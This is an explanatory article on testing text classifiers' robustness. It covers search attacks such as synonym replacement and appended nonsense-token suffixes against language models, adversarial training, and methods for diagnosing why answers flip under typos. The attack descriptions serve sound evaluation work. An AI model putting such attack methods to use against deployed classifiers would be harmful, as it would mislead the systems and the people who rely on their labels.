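Drops in accuracy are a poor way to compare the robustness of models with different abilities. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* reports that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU after vocabulary changes (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss), but tended to lose less on SQuAD, a reading test (−0.47). The MMLU result might mean that larger models are less robust, or only that they had more right answers to lose.

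### Search attacks on language models used as classifiers

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested only light changes to the prompt and say their conclusions may not extend to strong attacks. Even a text with 24 consistent answers could have a version that fails, and search attacks are designed to find such versions.

*PivotAttack* includes such attacks on older classifiers and on recent language models used as classifiers. The attack replaces words with near-synonyms and may run the classifier up to 100 times per text. Accuracy does have some predictive value here. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the accuracies and success rates for the eight classifiers have a rank correlation of about −0.85. But some classifiers with nearly the same accuracy have very different success rates:

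| Classifier and texts | Accuracy before the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, SST-2 | 95.3% | 51.1% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5, SST-2 | 95.8% | 29.6% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5, Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 97.0% | 32.1% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5, Amazon reviews | 97.1% | 6.5% |

ALBERT is a compact relative of BERT, and this Qwen2.5 model has 1.5 billion parameters. On the same sentences, the attack changed far more of ALBERT's answers than Qwen2.5's. Because the two models' accuracies are so close, the gap in attack success rates is between 21 and 23 points whichever denominator is used.

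The last two rows are harder to interpret. Amazon reviews average 79 words and Rotten Tomatoes reviews 18, so 100 runs cover much less of an Amazon review. The attack may have failed more often on Amazon because it ran out of tries rather than because the classifier's answers were more stable.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* because they changed the robustness of the same models. They fine-tuned language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters for tasks such as spam detection and sentiment classification. Their main attack adds ten nonsense tokens to the end of a text and searches for the tokens most likely to make the model mislabel it. They counted only texts that the model had labelled correctly before the attack.

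All the spam classifiers were at least 98% accurate, but attacks succeeded more often against some than others, and a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Howe and colleagues then trained the models on a mixture of ordinary and attacked texts. After five rounds, the attacks' success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, while accuracy on unchanged texts usually stayed the same or improved, so measuring only accuracy would have missed almost all of the training's effect.

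When Howe and colleagues put the nonsense at the beginning of the text instead of the end, models of every size lost most of the protection. A robustness figure therefore applies to a particular attack, and a good result on one attack can predict robustness to another as poorly as accuracy does.

### What would settle the dispute

Howe and colleagues' training experiment shows that accuracy can't replace a robustness test for strong search attacks. It is still unclear whether robustness to ordinary changes, such as typos and paraphrases, is separate from accuracy, because the evidence that it is comes from a few pairs of models and from rankings that may include random variation.

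A direct test would compare classifiers with nearly equal accuracy on the same dataset. The tester would use the same perturbations on every classifier's inputs, measure how often each classifier changes its answer when rerun on unchanged text, and count right-to-wrong changes on the texts that every classifier originally got right. Accuracy would be a sufficient guide to robustness against that kind of perturbation unless the share of correct answers lost on those texts differed between classifiers by more than random variation could explain.

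Repeating the comparison on several datasets would show whether robustness depends on the model alone or on both the model and the task. On most datasets, a generally robust model should turn fewer correct answers into wrong ones when the inputs change than equally accurate models do. If a different model did best on each dataset, the tester would still need a separate measurement for each task, but a general robustness score for a model would mean little.

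Such a test would also show which texts a classifier fails on. Even if accuracy and consistency were perfectly correlated, accuracy would only predict how many answers change. A developer who wants to fix the failures needs the texts, and two classifiers with equal accuracy and consistency may fail on entirely different ones.

The test would need many more than 100 texts per dataset. Suppose two classifiers are both right on 940 of 1,000 texts, and adding a typo makes the first wrong on 28 of them and the second wrong on 56, including 14 on which both fail. Then only the first fails on 14 texts and only the second fails on 42, and McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.001. With 100 texts, the counts might be one and four, and the exact p-value would be 0.38. On easy tasks, where classifiers rarely fail, a small sample could make two classifiers look equally robust when one fails twice as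 often.

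## Finding out why inputs went from right to wrong

A list of texts that went from right to wrong shows where a classifier fails but not why. Looking for features they share can mislead, because those features may be just as common among texts the classifier still labeled correctly after the same change. If 60% of the failures are short emails, for example, length is a clue only when short emails make up clearly less than 60% of the texts that stayed right.

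*Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from reading comprehension, where a model answers a question by picking words from a passage. Four of the ten experts in the study believed that a model called BiDAF was easily distracted and would, for instance, pick the wrong person when asked for a person. When the answer was a name, date or similar item, BiDAF was exactly right 80% of the time, and it was still right 79% of the time when the passage also contained others of the same kind. Without this comparison, the error count seems to support the experts' belief, since 192 errors, or 5.7% of BiDAF's total, were of the kind they described.

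The comparison group for inputs that went from right to wrong consists of texts that the classifier labelled correctly both before and after the same perturbation. Existing errors belong in neither group, and including them can hide a pattern. *Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension* (Wu, Arendt and Volkova, 2021) looked for patterns among all the errors on altered passages. BERT made 1,732 errors on the original passages and 1,766 on paraphrased ones, so most of the 1,766 were probably existing errors, and anything they had in common would be weak evidence about the effect of paraphrasing.

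### Ways to group the failures

For each group of texts, the number to calculate is the failure rate, the share of originally correct answers that became wrong.

The first way to group the failures is by type and size of perturbation. Typos in 10% of words may cause more failures than missing apostrophes in 5% simply by altering more words, so the effects of type and size need to be separated.

Grouping the failures by original and new label shows whether they run in one direction. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) had language models judge numerical claims true or false from written evidence. Replacing exact numbers with ranges that contained them, such as "between 20 and 30 percent" for "25 percent", lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on true claims from 84% to 62%. Its accuracy on false claims altered in the same way stayed at 96–97%. The ranges had made the model more likely to answer "false",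 which an average over both labels would have partly hidden.

Text length often seems important when it isn't. Wu, Arendt and Volkova found that the passages with errors had about the same spread of lengths as all passages, so length did not explain the errors. Aarnes and Setty found that Qwen3-32B wrote about 876 tokens of reasoning before a wrong answer and 397 before a right one. But the model produces that text, so long reasoning may be a sign of a difficult claim rather than the cause of the error. Length can also be a proxy for the number of edits, since a rule that alters 10% of words makes more changes to a longer text.

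The altered word may matter because it indicates the label, as "refund" does in an email about a return, or because a misspelling splits it into unfamiliar tokens. Token counts don't explain every failure, though. Tran gives examples in which right answers became wrong after a doubled space, which lengthened the token sequence, and after a swap of easily confused words, which left its length unchanged.

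The last way to group the inputs is by original margin, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels before the change. If a classifier gives "billing" 50% and "delivery" 45%, the margin is 5 percentage points, and a small disturbance can reverse their order.

A tester who tries twenty groupings will probably find one that differs by chance. To guard against this, the tester can look for patterns in half of the texts and check them in the other half.

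### French typos and the original margin

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the margin predicts failure. It uses 4,200 French texts from seven tasks, including rating product reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each text has a lightly and a heavily altered version, and the heavy version keeps all the light edits and adds more. A third of the texts lose apostrophes ("dun" for "d'un"), a third lose accents ("divise" for "divisé"), and a third have letters replaced by their neighbours on a French keyboard. The heavy versions change about 5% of words in the apostrophe group and 10% in the other two, and the light versions change about half as many. Language models and human reviewers checked that the reference answers still applied.

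Yu and colleagues tested six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and took each model's most probable answer, with no random draw. They set aside 840 texts for adjusting the models' probabilities, so the results cover 3,360. These are the results for the heavy changes:

| Model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Share of failures in lowest-margin quarter | Failure rate in that quarter | Failure rate in the rest |
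|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.79 | 115 | 55 | 86% | 15.9% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.31 | 90 | 46 | 83% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.68 | 79 | 56 | 94% | 10.9% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.34 | 178 | 133 | 63% | 21.6% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.16 | 116 | 77 | 85% | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.63 | 90 | 69 | 87% | 11.8% | 0.6% |

The quarters divide each model's originally correct answers by margin. The lowest quarter contained 63% to 94% of the failures under heavy changes and 73% to 97% under light ones, compared with the roughly 25% expected if failures were unrelated to margin. The last two columns follow from the paper's counts and each model's original accuracy.

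The margin predicts which answers are vulnerable, but this is not evidence that typos have a special effect, because low-margin answers would also be the first to change under a paraphrase. The quarters also combine seven tasks with two to five possible answers. If models tend to have small margins on the harder tasks, some of the pattern may come from differences between tasks, so a tester should repeat the analysis within each task.

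A failure with a large original margin is more informative, because a small disturbance doesn't easily explain it. Only 5 of Qwen3-32B's 79 failures had original margins in the upper three quarters, and a developer could read those first.

Heavy keyboard typos lowered every model's accuracy the most, by 0.89 to 4.02 points. Missing accents affected the same share of words but did less damage, so the share of altered words doesn't explain that difference. However, each type of change was tested on its own set of texts, which weakens the comparison. The comparison with apostrophe changes is even weaker because they altered only half as many words.

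Yu and colleagues also ran a spelling corrector, LanguageTool, on the altered texts. Under heavy changes, it raised accuracy by 0.21 to 0.92 points. For Qwen3-8B, it turned 83 wrong answers right and 52 right answers wrong. The 52 are not necessarily the corrector's mistakes, because even a perfect corrector would turn some right answers wrong. It would return every text to its original form, and the model to its original answers. That would recover the 115 answers that the changes had turned from right to wrong, but it would also undo the 55 that they had turned from wrong to right, for a net gain of 60. LanguageTool's net gain of 31 was about half of that. For the other models, the share ranged from 18% to 59%.

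The models' probabilities also became less reliable. When Qwen3-14B gave its answer a probability of 40% to 50%, it was right 51% of the time on the original texts and 34% on the heavily altered ones. Yu and colleagues improved the probabilities with a correction fitted on original texts. The correction leaves the most probable answer the same, so it could not fix any right-to-wrong changes, but it would help a system that sends uncertain cases to a person.

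### Undoing one edit at a time

A comparison between groups shows that a feature is associated with failure. To test whether a particular edit caused a particular failure, the tester can undo only that edit and rerun the classifier.

Suppose a classifier labels the review "A funny film with a brilliant cast and a clever script" positive, but negative after typos in "funny", "brilliant" and "clever". With three edits, there are only eight possible versions:

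| Misspelled words | Predicted label |
|---|---|
| None | Positive |
| "funny", "brilliant" and "clever" | Negative |
| "brilliant" and "clever" | Negative |
| "funny" and "clever" | Positive |
| "funny" and "brilliant" | Positive |
| Only "funny" | Positive |
| Only "brilliant" | Positive |
| Only "clever" | Positive |

Correcting "funny" changes nothing, but correcting either "brilliant" or "clever" restores the right answer. The classifier therefore fails on this input only when both of those words are misspelled. If no single correction had restored the answer, the tester would have had to undo edits in pairs. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical because ten edits give 1,024 versions, whereas undoing each edit on its own takes only ten runs.

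TextFooler, a search attack, stops at the first replacement that changes the prediction, so undoing that replacement always restores the right answer if the classifier is deterministic. The tester learns more by undoing the earlier replacements, some of which may have been unnecessary. If a model's answers vary between runs, the tester needs to run each version several times.

Undoing any edit brings a text closer to its original, so getting the right answer back by correcting the suspected word does not prove that this word caused the error. The control is to undo a different edit in the same text. If, across many failures, correcting the suspected word restores far more right answers than correcting another altered word does, the suspicion is probably right.

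The classifier may have failed because it could no longer recognize the word, or because the misspelled form misled it. Yu and colleagues tested this by deleting the altered words. Across all texts, the models did better with the misspelled words than without them, so the misspellings still carried useful information. But on the 178 texts where Gemma-3-4B failed, it did better with the words deleted. The heavy changes had reduced the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer by an average of 3.5 on a logarithmic scale, and deleting the words recovered 1.5 of that. This suggests that the misspellings misled the model, but selection may explain part of the recovery, because Yu and colleagues chose texts whose misspelled version had failed, and almost any other version would tend to do better. Gemma-3-12B showed the same pattern, while the other four models showed no clear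 difference.

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues ran a similar test on a whole group of errors, replacing BiDAF's wrong answer with "#" in each of its 192 distraction errors. BiDAF then chose the right answer in 91 cases, a different wrong answer in 56 and the same place in the passage in 45. Distractors had therefore caused about half of these errors, even though BiDAF was hardly less accurate on questions with distractors. A developer needs both results, because a problem that causes some errors may still not be worth fixing first.

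### Tools for grouping errors

Errudite, the software that Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues built for this work, has a query language for defining groups exactly, such as "questions longer than 20 tokens". It shows the error rate in each group and can apply one rewriting rule to every member. Its interface covers only reading comprehension and questions about images, so a tester would have to adapt the code for text classification. The software also looks abandoned, since its code page lists no published releases and requires Python 3.6, which stopped receiving updates in 2021.

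*Azimuth* (2022) presents a tool for text classification that runs the classifier with and without perturbations and tags the texts whose predictions changed. Users can filter texts by label, length and confidence, and record a proposed fix for each one. To find right-to-wrong changes, they also have to select the texts that the classifier labeled correctly before perturbation.

Azimuth seems to be dormant too. In May 2026, the *azimuth* page on the software index Ecosyste.ms showed 51 open issues and no code changes for more than a year, though its data were about nine months old. Azimuth also requires Python 3.9, which stopped receiving updates in 2025.

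Robustness Gym, released in 2021, combines tests on subgroups, altered texts, search attacks and ready-made test sets in one report. It helps find the groups on which a classifier does badly, but it doesn't establish why. It may no longer run with current software, so it's worth checking this before planning to use it.

*SEAL*, a tool from 2022, automatically finds groups of inputs with high error rates and uses language models to describe what the inputs in each group have in common. Each description is a hypothesis, so the tester has to check how often it also fits texts that the classifier still labeled correctly after the change.

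A tester doesn't need any of these tools for the basic analysis. They can calculate the failure rates in a spreadsheet, using the per-text records from the before-and-after test.

### From counts to a diagnosis

In this invented example, a company's classifier sorts 1,000 customer emails by topic and gets 900 right. The tester applies three fixed perturbations separately and counts how many of the 900 emails go from right to wrong under each, grouped by whether the original margin was below or above 20 percentage points.

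| Perturbation | Small margin (200 emails) | Large margin (700 emails) | All 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos in 10% of words | 50 (25%) | 35 (5%) | 85 (9.4%) |
| Synonyms for 10% of words | 44 (22%) | 7 (1%) | 51 (5.7%) |
| Missing punctuation | 16 (8%) | 7 (1%) | 23 (2.6%) |

Typos and synonyms cause about the same number of failures on small-margin emails, but typos cause five times as many as synonyms on large-margin emails. The 35 large-margin emails that failed with typos are therefore the ones to investigate.

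The tester compares the 35 failures with the 665 large-margin emails that stayed right despite typos. Short emails make up 60% of both groups (21 of 35 and 399 of 665), so length doesn't explain the failures. A typo in a topic word, such as "refund" or "invoice", occurs in 28 of the failures and only 133 of the others. The failure rate is 17% (28/161) when a topic word has a typo and 1.3% (7/539) when none does.

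It is hard to check with a spreadsheet whether the rest of the email still makes the topic clear, so two people read a sample. They need a precise question, because even experts apply vague categories differently. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues asked ten experts to recreate a published category of BiDAF's errors, which covered answers with imprecise boundaries. The share of all errors that each expert put in the category ranged from 13.8% to 45.2%, although the experts rated their confidence in their groupings at 4.8 out of 5 on average.

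The readers separately answer the question "Is the misspelled word the only one that identifies the topic?" for the 35 failures and a random 35 of the 665 emails that the classifier still labeled correctly. The two groups are mixed together so that the readers don't know which emails are failures.

| | Second reader: yes | Second reader: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First reader: yes** | 24 | 4 |
| **First reader: no** | 6 | 36 |

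They agree on 60 of the 70 emails, or 86%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Since the first reader said yes to 28 emails and the second to 30, the expected rate is

(28/70)(30/70) + (42/70)(40/70) ≈ 0.51

Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the readers achieved. Here it is (0.86 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), or about 0.71. That is good enough to continue, but the ten disagreements may show where the question is unclear.

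After discussion, the readers settle on yes for 25 of the 35 failures and 4 of the 35 emails that stayed right. The sample contains every failure but only about one in nineteen of the 665 emails that stayed right, so those 4 represent about 76. The estimated failure rate is therefore 25/(25 + 76), or 25%, for emails marked yes and 10/(10 + 589), or 1.7%, for the remaining large-margin emails. Without the scaling, the rate for emails marked yes would be wrongly calculated as 25/29, or 86%.

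Finally, the tester corrects only the topic word in each of the 25 failures, and the classifier then gets 22 right. When the tester instead corrects one other typo in each, it gets 3 right. The tester concludes that the classifier often relies on a single correctly spelled word when the email has few other clues.

If the classifier is a language model that writes out its reasoning, the readers can study that too. Aarnes and Setty found that models often dismissed the minus sign in a claim such as "-4%" as a misplaced hyphen. A written explanation may not reflect what produced the answer, so the tester should treat it as another hypothesis. Replacing "-4%" with "minus 4 percent" would test this one directly.

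### Existing errors and their remedies

The company's classifier also got 100 emails wrong before any change. These need the same analysis, but the comparison group is the 900 emails it got right. Suppose 45 of the 100 emails it got wrong raise two topics, such as a late parcel and a wrong charge, and so do 90 of the 900 it got right. The error rate is then 45/135, or 33%, on two-topic emails and 55/865, or 6.4%, on the rest, a difference that has nothing to do with spelling.

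| Finding | Affected emails | Possible remedy | What should improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only topic word is misspelled | Right to wrong | Correct spelling first, or train on misspelled topic words | Failure rate under typos |
| The email raises two topics | Existing errors | Allow two labels, or set a rule for choosing one and retrain | Accuracy on unchanged emails |
| The original margin is small | Both | Send the email to a person | Number of wrong answers the company acts on |

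If a spelling corrector fixed only the 22 failures that the tester had repaired by hand, typos would cause 63 failures instead of 85, and all 100 existing errors would remain. Yu and colleagues' results show that a corrector may do little for existing errors. When they ran LanguageTool on the original French texts, it corrected 2 to 9 of each model's 650 to 1,263 existing errors and turned 3 to 10 right answers wrong.

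Fixing one kind of error can cause more of the other. Aarnes and Setty replaced the numbers in true claims with "#" signs and counted "false" as the correct answer, because the evidence no longer supported the claim as written. Qwen3-32B answered "false" for only 16% of these claims. After the researchers added examples of altered claims to the prompt, that rose to 68%, but the model's accuracy on the original true claims fell from 84% to 79%. A developer should therefore rerun both the original and the changed texts after every fix.
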